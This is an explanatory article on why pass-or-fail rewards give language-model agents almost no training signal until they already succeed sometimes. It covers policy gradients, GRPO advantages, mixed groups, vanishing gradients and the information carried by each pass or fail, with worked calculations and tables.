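# The sparse-reward problem in training language-model agents: why an untrained model never gets a useful signal

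## What is a sparse reward, and how is a language-model agent trained on one?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run programs. Suppose a developer gives such an agent a bug report from a large project. The agent searches the code, opens a few files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries something else, perhaps for an hour, and then submits its change. If the project's maintainers accept the change and merge it into the shared code, the agent receives a reward of 1. If they reject it, the agent receives 0. The individual steps earn no reward of their own.

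A *sparse reward* is one that is zero for almost all attempts or steps. Sparse rewards are an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward. They matter again for language-model agents because a pass-or-fail result is often the easiest thing to collect about an agent's work. This kind of training works by making successful behaviour more frequent, but a model that starts from random weights will practically never succeed at a task such as fixing a bug, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. There is no simple answer to how much a model must already be able to do before it can learn from the reward.

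Trainers mostly base rewards on automatic tests rather than on whether a maintainer merges the change, because maintainers are slow and reject changes for many reasons. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, agents make several attempts at each software task and receive a reward based on tests.

### Tokens, policies and attempts

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on all the text so far, and the surrounding software draws one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability is called a *policy*, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation in which this policy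 acts as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward as typically zero at every step except the last.

Some of the tokens an agent generates spell out a command, such as one to run the tests. The software then stops the model, executes the command and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there (Wolfe, 2026, *Agentic RL*). The text of a long session therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the machine it works on, but only the model's own tokens count as actions of the policy.

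An *attempt* is one complete try, from bug report to final verdict (papers also write "rollout", "trajectory" or "episode"). An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final result of the attempt; here it is always 1 or 0. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model approaches the same bug differently each time and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt by the current model succeeds at a given task. It depends on both the model and the task, and it changes as the model is trained. With a reward of 1 or 0, the pass rate equals the average reward, so raising one raises the other.

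Researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that fixes a bug a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 90%.

### Learning from text and learning from reward

Trainers have two quite different ways of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities.

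In next-token prediction, the trainer takes an existing text and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The trainer then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. A page of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand corrections. Even a model that produces pure gibberish gets all of them, because the right answers come from the page.

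In reward training, the model learns only from its own attempts, without examples to copy. Training scores each attempt and adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better attempts become more likely. This is attractive because nobody needs to know how to fix the bug. A person or test program only has to recognise that it no longer occurs.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about training models to do mathematics, describes both kinds of training with a single formula. Each token contributes a change to the weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In training on example solutions, the tokens come from a collection that people selected, and the coefficient is always 1. In reward training, the model generates the tokens itself, and the coefficient depends on the score.

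Developers usually apply the methods in a fixed order. The model starts with random weights and outputs noise. *Pretraining* then trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example solutions, which for an agent can be records of successful sessions. Reward training comes last. Here, *base model* means the model at the start of reward training, though many authors use the term only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining.

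Supervised fine-tuning comes first for a practical reason, which Guo and Zhang (2026) give in *Reinforcement Learning in LLM and Agentic Training*, a guide with an emphasis on software engineering. They warn that without it a model often produces nothing meaningful early in reward training, so its rewards stay near zero. Some projects skip that stage. Wolfe describes one, ToRL, that started reward training on competition mathematics with models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, using a prompt that encouraged them to write and run code.

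### The policy gradient

Most reward training of language models uses a *policy gradient*, a family of methods that make the actions of better-rewarded attempts more likely. Write τ for an attempt, R(τ) for its reward, π(τ) for the probability that the current model makes exactly that attempt, and J for the average reward. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that makes a quantity rise fastest. The rule is then:

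∇J = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ) ]

where E stands for the average over the model's own attempts. In words: let the model make some attempts, work out for each one the change in the weights that would make that very attempt more likely, multiply the change by the reward, and average.

The derivation starts with the average reward, which is a sum over all possible attempts of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the gradient of the sum gives another average over attempts, which a trainer can estimate by sampling. The method therefore works even when the reward is a maintainer's decision, because the trainer needs only the decision and not a formula for how the maintainer makes it.

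The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. The reward multiplies every term. The terms for test output and error messages drop out of the gradient because their probabilities do not depend on the model's weights.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula in this raw form trains the model to imitate its own successes. A failed attempt contributes nothing, and a successful one contributes the same as next-token training on its text would.

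### Baselines, advantages and GRPO

The raw rule is correct on average but noisy. It also gives equal weight to a success on a bug the model nearly always fixes and a success on one it has almost never fixed, although only the rare success provides much new information. The usual solution is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward on that task. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an attempt scored than the baseline. Failures now affect the update too, because their advantage is negative and the update makes their tokens less likely.

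Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a baseline that does not depend on the action introduces no bias and usually reduces the variance of the estimate.

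The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older policy-gradient method, trains a second network to predict the reward, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that this network is typically about as large as the model itself. The paper's alternative, *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), does without it. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

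advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Take eight attempts at one bug, of which two succeed. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their average is 0.25. The successes lie 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it. The mean of the squared distances is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success therefore receives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two pushes up and the six pushes down add up to zero. Every token that the model wrote in a successful attempt gets +1.73, whatever that token did. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

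Had all eight failed, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero, which is how training comes to a standstill in Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*

The full method also limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* started its experiment with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. It sampled 64 answers to each question, drawn from a pool of about 144,000, and scored them with a learned reward model. Later work, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses a program to check each answer and score it 0 or 1.

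People disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division matters most for lopsided groups. With it, a lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each success in a group of four successes and four failures gets only +1. Without it, the advantages are +0.875 and +0.5. Guo and Zhang describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division on the grounds that groups with nearly uniform results carry little useful signal and should not have their advantages inflated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions with only a few correct answers then count for less, even though those answers may be valuable. For a model that has only just begun to solve a task, this concern seems stronger than the argument for dropping the division.

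GRPO is common, but not all developers use it. According to Wolfe, the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks because their software cuts very long attempts into pieces. Attempts at the same task then yield different numbers of pieces, which makes them awkward to compare as a group.

### Two difficulties under one word

"Sparse" can describe what happens inside an attempt or what happens across many attempts, and the two cause different trouble.

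The reward comes only at the end of an attempt and does not show which steps earned it. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt fails after one bad tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound steps after that, GRPO penalises all of them equally. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter attempts. Averaging over many attempts helps, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but the noise is considerable. Guo and Zhang show that the variance of the summed token gradients grows in proportion to the number of tokens if the terms are independent, and up to the square of that number if they are correlated.

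When rewards are sparse, an agent may never succeed in any of its attempts. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, and they use a small game to distinguish the two problems. An agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. It must first stumble on that sequence through exploration. Only then can it begin credit assignment, which here means working out that the key mattered.

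Either difficulty can occur without the other. An agent that fixes half its bugs in sessions of 64 turns succeeds often but has a bad credit assignment problem. A model that must guess a secret nine-digit number would be right only once in a billion random guesses, but credit assignment would be easy because every digit of a correct guess helped earn the reward. The two difficulties are connected by the smallest share of successes that a learning method needs before it starts to converge on good behaviour. Pignatelli and colleagues called the size of that share a fundamental open question in 2023.

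Finding a first success is the main subject here, because a method for assigning credit has nothing to work on until there is one.

Both difficulties go back to the early years of artificial intelligence. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, observed that on hard problems a small change to a program usually alters its performance either not at all or enormously, so a learner is on flat ground with no slope to follow. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon" and expected it wherever a trainer can detect only a complete solution. The same paper set out the credit assignment problem, with writing a computer program as one of its examples. It also discussed a system by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer, ran them, and made the instructions in successful programs more likely to reappear. The system learned to solve some extremely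 simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have, so the reward was doing harm. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because single instructions got credit that belonged to groups of instructions working together.

Minsky's proposed remedies are still the main ones. One is *partial credit*, which rewards progress short of full success, such as solving a subproblem (researchers now speak of dense or process rewards). The other is a *curriculum*, which means choosing or ordering training tasks so that the learner can solve some of them. Minsky required that the machine be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with the resources it starts with.

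## Why does an untrained model get no signal from a pass-or-fail reward?

A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. In a typical vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token has a probability of about 1/100,000, or 10⁻⁵. These probabilities multiply, so the model writes one particular ten-token bug fix with a probability of about (10⁻⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰.

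A real network with random weights favors some tokens slightly, but these biases are unrelated to the bug, so they lower the probability of the correct fix about as often as they raise it. Ten tokens is also a low estimate, because it covers only about one short line of code. A coding agent must also issue a command in the right format, name the right file and submit the result. If that takes another 30 exact tokens, the probability falls to 10⁻²⁰⁰.

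### The odds of a first success

Most bugs have more than one acceptable fix, but this hardly helps. A billion billion acceptable ten-token fixes would raise the chance from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻³². For one in every million random ten-token strings to repair the bug, there would have to be 10⁴⁴ acceptable fixes.

Counting the acceptable tokens at each position leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would work at each of the ten positions, which is far more freedom than a line of code allows. An untrained model then gets each position right with probability 1/100, and the whole line right with probability 10⁻²⁰. Tokens that can be anything, such as the wording of a comment, don't lower this probability, but each additional token that has to be exactly right divides it by 100,000.

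If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. About 3/p attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. This is because the probability that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np), and that bound falls to 5% when N = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents for simulated household and science tasks, derives the general result that ln(1/δ)/p attempts are enough to see a success with probability at least 1 − δ.

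For the ten-token fix, 3/p is 3 × 10⁵⁰ attempts. A computer that had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Even if the bug had a billion billion acceptable fixes, the computer would have had about a four in a million chance of finding one.

Even at much less extreme pass rates, an agent needs a lot of time and compute to succeed once. At p = 10⁻⁵, a 95% chance of at least one success on a task takes about 300,000 attempts. If each attempt lasts an hour, that is 34 years of agent time. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, as in the SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, it is about 39 billion tokens. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages 1/p over tasks to measure *coverage*, or how readily a model produces a successful answer.

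Trainers do not know p in advance, and a run of failures tells them little about it. By the same rule, a model that has failed N times in a row probably has a pass rate below 3/N, but the rate could be anywhere from just below that to effectively zero. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two pretrained models try 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times each. The 1.5-billion-weight model never solved 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-weight model never solved 25.8%. (Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that its authors are investigating an issue in it.) Fifty straight failures are compatible with a pass rate of 5%, so some of these problems may have been nearly within reach and others hopeless, but all of them would have produced the same rewards.

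### What an update does with a batch of failures

Suppose a trainer samples 4,096 attempts from the random model. All of them fail, so each gets a reward of zero. The raw policy-gradient rule multiplies each attempt's reward by ∇ log π, the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely, and averages the results. Here the average is zero, so the weights don't change.

Huang and colleagues note that the estimated gradient with 0/1 rewards is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero. The model stays the same, so the next batch has the same odds of containing a correct response.

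GRPO also gets no signal from the reward when all attempts in a group score the same, because their advantages are all zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so software avoids the undefined 0/0 by adding a tiny constant to the denominator or defining the advantages of such a group as zero. Some trainers use a baseline that averages only the *other* attempts in the group. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this variant also gives exactly zero.

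PPO differs slightly because its baseline comes from a second network, whose predictions are arbitrary at first. The first failures can therefore receive nonzero advantages. These advantages are unrelated to the bug, and they fade as the second network learns to predict a reward of 0 every time.

The proof for GRPO covers only the part of the update that comes from the reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy can also change the weights, but at the start the model and its reference copy are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Later, it could only move the model back towards its random starting point.

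Groups in which every attempt succeeds give a zero update too, but there the model has already learned the task. A group contributes only if it is *mixed*, with at least one success and at least one failure. All G attempts succeed with probability pᴳ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. This leaves:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate p | Mixed groups, 8 attempts each | Mixed groups, 32 attempts each | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
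|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 299 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.008% | 0.03% | about 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |

*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that at least half of all groups of eight attempts are mixed only when the pass rate is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Within that wide band, the exact pass rate makes little difference. Well below it, the share of mixed groups is about eight times the pass rate. With 1,000 tasks per update and eight attempts at each, a pass rate of 1% yields about 77 mixed groups per update. A pass rate of 10⁻⁵ yields about one every dozen updates, and a pass rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ will never yield one.

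The formula applies to one task at a time, and the average pass rate over many tasks can be above zero even when no task gives a signal. An agent that always fixes one of ten bugs and never fixes the other nine has an average pass rate of 10%, but none of its groups is mixed. If it instead fixed each bug 10% of the time, the average would be the same, but 57% of its groups would be mixed.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call the shortage of mixed groups "signal starvation". They trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to complete tasks in simulated everyday apps. Earlier work on AppWorld left out the hardest tasks after finding them harmful to training, which Pu and colleagues blame on the small groups used in that work. With small groups, a hard task usually contributes nothing. When only one of n attempts succeeds,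 GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √(n − 1), so a single lucky attempt dominates the group's update. Hard tasks could well look harmful when their signal is usually absent and otherwise erratic.

Their remedy is to measure the pass rate on the hardest tasks in a pilot run and choose the group size accordingly. For a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises the share of mixed groups, those with both passes and failures, from 34% to 81%. This works for a model that succeeds occasionally, but not for one that almost never does. At a pass rate of 10⁻⁵, getting 95% of groups mixed would take about 300,000 attempts per group, for every task at every update.

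### The exact gradient is tiny too

So far, this might look like bad luck in sampling. The policy gradient is an average over all possible attempts, and a batch only estimates it, so the estimate can be zero most of the time and still be right on average. *Where Groups Split* (2026) works through the case of a 5% pass rate and groups of eight. About 66% of groups contribute exactly zero, yet the squared advantages (before any division) still add up to 0.33 per group on average, because the groups with both passes and failures make up for the rest.

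Even if a trainer had unlimited computing power and could compute the exact gradient by averaging over every possible text, that gradient would be tiny for an untrained model.

To see why, pick any direction u in the space of weights and ask how fast the average reward J rises along it. The gradient is the average of reward times push. The pushes of all possible attempts average out to zero, which is also the reason that subtracting a baseline is harmless. The average product of two quantities, one of which averages zero, is their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together:

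slope of J along u = Cov(R, u · ∇ log π)

The size of a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. A reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

|slope of J along u| ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × S(u)

S(u), the policy's sensitivity along u, is the standard deviation of the push along u across the model's own attempts. It measures how strongly a small step along u changes the log-probabilities of the texts the model produces. Its square is the Fisher information in that direction. *AWPO* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, bounds the gradient in much the same way.

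The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.5 at a pass rate of one half, about 0.1 at 1%, 0.003 at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻²⁵ at 10⁻⁵⁰. When the reward hardly varies, the parameter updates from different attempts can covary with it very little.

This is only an upper limit, and the true gradient is usually much smaller. With 0/1 rewards, the gradient equals the pass rate p times the average push of the successful attempts. If no single push can exceed a certain size, the gradient shrinks in proportion to p. It also equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average push of the successes and that of the failures. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the corresponding expression for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)). The division makes the gradient for rare successes larger, but it still goes to zero as the pass rate does.

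In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result for any reward with a limited range. If the reward for a prompt has a small standard deviation under the current model, the expected gradient for that prompt is also small, however poor the average reward. They showed that the same is true of PPO. They also tested two older pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a poor average reward with almost no spread, and reward training barely improved the results on those prompts. Controlled experiments ruled out insufficient exploration as the explanation.

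Razin and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output were inadequate fixes. Adam, a standard optimizer that they used, did not help either. It rescales the update as a whole, so prompts with almost no spread in reward still contribute next to nothing compared with the others. More random sampling would be especially pointless for an untrained model, whose output is already about as random as it can be.

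*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows why the update is so small. It analyses a simplified policy trained with exact gradients, where each possible output contributes to the update in proportion to its probability times its advantage. A text that the model almost never writes therefore has almost no influence, even though the exact gradient takes every text into account. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible text. Raising the probability of the right text from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ would then take about 5 × 10⁴⁹ steps at a learning rate of 1.

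*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a principled way to scale up this tiny gradient. Ordinary reward training maximizes p, the probability of success, but this method maximizes log p, much as next-token training maximizes the logarithm of a probability. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the small factor cancels exactly and leaves the average push of the successful attempts. Estimating that average requires successful attempts, so the update is still zero when a batch contains none.

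Next-token training avoids this difficulty because the training text supplies the correct answer. Suppose the random model gets the ten-token fix as an example to copy. The network computes a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. For each correct token, the gradient of next-token training with respect to its raw score is 1 − 10⁻⁵, almost the largest possible value, because the model gave that token so little probability. In reward training, the exact gradient with respect to the same score is about 10⁻⁵⁰.

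Multiplying the gradient also multiplies its noise. Song and colleagues make this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio that does not depend on scale. They divide the average contribution of a single attempt to the gradient in some direction by that contribution's typical size (the root mean square). With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, only the fraction p of attempts that succeed contribute anything. The average therefore shrinks in proportion to p but the typical size only in proportion to √p, so the ratio cannot exceed √p in any direction.

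At a pass rate of 1%, the signal-to-noise ratio for one attempt is at most 0.1. Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so at a pass rate of p, the trainer needs on the order of 1/p attempts to tell whether a given weight should go up or down. That means roughly 100 attempts at a pass rate of 1%, and 100,000 at 10⁻⁵. This assumes that all the attempts come from the same fixed model, which is reasonable when the model is not yet learning anything.

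### Why failures teach so little

A trainer could try to get a signal from failed attempts by giving a reward of −1 for failure and 0 for success. Under the raw rule, a batch of failures would then change the weights, making each failed text less likely.

On average, though, the training is the same as before. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 subtracts 1 from every reward, and, as with a baseline, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient. A batch of failures now moves the model's weights, but nearly all of that movement is noise.

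The same fact shows exactly how much a failure is worth. Because all the pushes average out to zero,

p × (average push of successes) + (1 − p) × (average push of failures) = 0

Moving away from the average failure therefore leads in the right direction, but the average push from failures is only p/(1 − p) times as large as the average push from successes, where p is the pass rate. The two are equal if the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the average push from failures is 1/99 as large. For the random model and its ten-token fix, the fraction is 10⁻⁵⁰.

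A failure shows only that one of the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts does not fix the bug. Suppose the trainer could set the probability of each failed text to zero and divide what it removed equally among all the others. After a billion different failures, the probability of the right fix would have grown by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁴¹, because nearly all the probability taken from the failures would have gone to other texts that also fail. In information theory terms, a failure carries almost no information because it was almost certain beforehand.

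Making one text less likely also affects similar texts, but this does not help a random model rule out many failures at once, because its failures share no useful pattern. They contain the tokens of the right fix about as often as any other tokens. An update that pushes against everything in the batch therefore makes the right tokens less likely about as often as the wrong ones.

A failed attempt provides a useful signal when the model has already narrowed down the possibilities. Suppose an agent puts most of its probability on two fixes, one of which is right. If it tries the wrong one, making that fix less likely moves most of the lost probability to the right one. A random model spreads its probability over far more options, so making one wrong option less likely barely raises the probability of the right one.

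GRPO can learn from failures, but *HPO* (2026), a paper on sparse rewards, states that a failed attempt gets a negative advantage only if at least one other attempt in its group succeeds. In groups of eight with a pass rate of 1%, about 6.7% of attempts get a negative advantage and 1% get a positive one, so failures outnumber successes in the updates by nearly seven to one. The other 92% of attempts have no effect.

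Penalizing models for failing difficult tasks has worked badly in experiments. The mathematics behind *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* allows an update that makes all the sampled texts less likely when every attempt fails, but the paper leaves it out because training worked better without it. Prakash and Buvanesh used puzzles about finding a path through a graph to test a method that penalizes failures more heavily the more often the model fails. The large negative updates made the model repeat the same characters, and its success rate stayed at zero. Keeping the model closer to its starting point stopped the repetition, but the model still did not solve the hard puzzles.

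A failed attempt may result in useful written feedback, such as an error message showing which line crashed or a maintainer's explanation of why a change is wrong. A reward of 0 contains none of this information. Song and colleagues developed methods that use written feedback during training, so their model receives more than a pass or a fail.

### An agent that is right most of the time

Unlike an untrained model, a competent agent already writes sensible code and issues valid commands. Suppose its task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. If each step independently goes right with probability q, the pass rate is q²⁰.

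| Reliability of each step | Pass rate for 20 steps | Mixed groups, 8 attempts each | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about one in a million | 0.0008% | about 3 million |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.6% | about 3,800 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 9% | about 260 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 65% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 97% | 7 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 0.5 to 0.9 makes success at the whole 20-step task more than 100,000 times as likely. At 0.5, the model passes too rarely for reward training to work, but at 0.9, most groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures, which gives training a usable signal. Small gains also multiply across the steps. If each step becomes 1% more reliable in relative terms, say from 0.90 to 0.909, the pass rate rises by about 22%.

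Because the success rates of individual steps multiply, longer tasks are also much harder to start learning. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. In a simplified model of such tasks, *h1* (2025) shows that the batch needed for useful progress grows exponentially with the number of steps when a trainer rewards only full success. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove a similar exponential decline in the signal-to-noise ratio in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. In one of their simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

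A real agent's pass rate does not follow q²⁰ exactly. An agent that runs the tests after each edit can notice and undo a mistake, so its pass rate can be well above q²⁰. Steps can also depend on each other, so an agent that misreads the bug report may do everything after that correctly and still fail. In both cases, the pass rate depends steeply on how reliable the agent is at each step.

The random model follows the same formula, with ten steps and a reliability of 10⁻⁵ per step. Doubling the probability of each correct token would make the ten-token fix 1,024 times as likely, but this only raises its probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 10⁻⁴⁷. The model would have to give each correct token a probability of about 0.32 to write the fix once in 100,000 attempts, and about 0.63 to write it once in a hundred. The pass-or-fail reward cannot produce that improvement, because the reward is almost always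 0 until the model has made most of it.

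## How much can one pass-or-fail result teach?

Information theory can measure how little a failed attempt teaches. Its unit, the *bit*, is the information in the result of one fair coin flip. Observing an event with probability p gives −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely result gives more information than a likely one.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, compares next-token training with reward training using the unfinished sentence "The sky is". In next-token training, an untrained model gets the correct next word, "blue". It had given that word a probability of 0.001%, and the update strengthens whatever would have led to it. In reward training, the model tries "halcyon" and then "serendipity", and learns only that each is wrong. To find "blue", it may need about as many guesses as its vocabulary has tokens.

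### Counting the bits

A model that sees the right answer gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given that answer. For "blue", p is 10⁻⁵ and the gain is 16.6 bits. A model that only learns whether its guess passed gains −log₂ p bits from a pass and −log₂(1 − p) bits from a failure. On average, it gains at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from one pass-or-fail result is the *entropy* of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 10⁻⁵, it is 0.00018 bits. A pass would yield the full 16.6 bits, but it happens once in 100,000 attempts, and each failure yields only 0.000014 bits. At p = 0.5, seeing the answer and learning the result each yield 1 bit.

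| Pass rate p | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass or fail, at most | Attempts needed to match one answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁵⁰ |

On average, seeing the answer teaches a model at least as much as a pass-or-fail result on its guess, because the answer also reveals whether the guess was right. For example, a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gains an average of 1.49 bits from seeing the answer, and 0.91 from guessing and learning the result. The formulas seem to favor reward training above a pass rate of one half. At 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 for a pass-or-fail result. But the first number applies only when the answer is the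 one the model thought most likely, while the second is an average over passes and failures.

The 16.6 bits come from whoever supplied the answer. A blog post of short proofs, *sft v rl* (2025), shows that the advantage disappears if the trainer has to find a correct example by sampling from the model, because that takes about 1/p attempts and each attempt gives at most 1 bit. Grouping the attempts doesn't restore the advantage. If the answer is a single token, eight attempts together give at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, and far less when the model is guessing among thousands of tokens.

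*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the prediction in a small experiment of 60 training runs on a very simple task, memorizing a random number between 1 and N. Models that were shown the number learned it at once, while models that were told only whether their guess was right needed a number of attempts roughly proportional to N.

### Why a pass rate of one half is the most informative

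Entropy is highest at a pass rate of 50%, where the result is hardest to predict. The peak is broad, so an attempt still yields up to 0.81 bits at 25% or 75%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that three other measures peak at the same point, a 50% pass rate: the chance of a mixed group, the sum of the squared advantages, and the number of pairs that contrast a success with a failure. Eight attempts with four successes contain 16 such pairs, but eight attempts with one success contain only seven. The researchers steered coding agents towards 50% by starting some attempts partway through an earlier one. If the agent mostly failed at a task, it continued from part of a successful attempt, and if it mostly succeeded, it continued from part of a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with 14 billion weights trained this way matched the ordinary method's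 best score in about half the time.

Learning may slow even faster than the entropy falls. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a learning speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5 for an idealized version of GRPO. By that formula, a model learns about 4.6 times more slowly at a pass rate of 10% than at 50%, and about 127 times more slowly at 1%.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a trainer should use only tasks with a 50% pass rate. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), a small model learning an arithmetic puzzle did better with a target pass rate of 50% than with 30% or 70%. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), however, reports that examples with low success rates contributed the most. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving from medium to moderately harder tasks worked better than staying with medium ones, but moving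 to much harder tasks hurt.

These results are consistent because entropy measures how much the model can learn from its next attempt, not how much it still has to learn. At a pass rate of 50%, the model is only 1 bit away from certain success. At 5% it is 4.3 bits away, so it has more to learn from the task, even though each attempt yields at most 0.29 bits. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) accordingly treats 50% as a sensible default and notes that the usual arguments for it are not proofs. Errors in the reward, or several valid ways to solve a task, can shift the best value.

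### The same curve on a logarithmic scale

Patel argues that a chart of the information gained per attempt is misleading if it plots pass rate on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1. Reward training looks respectable on that chart because an attempt yields at least half a bit over most of the range. But Patel takes scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it, to suggest that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% would then take as much compute as going from 10% to 100%, so the chart should give both the same width.

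On that scale, the path from 10⁻⁵ to 1 has five equal stretches. An attempt yields less than a tenth of a bit in the first three and doesn't yield half a bit until the last. Reward training is therefore competitive only near the end, when the model is already fairly good.

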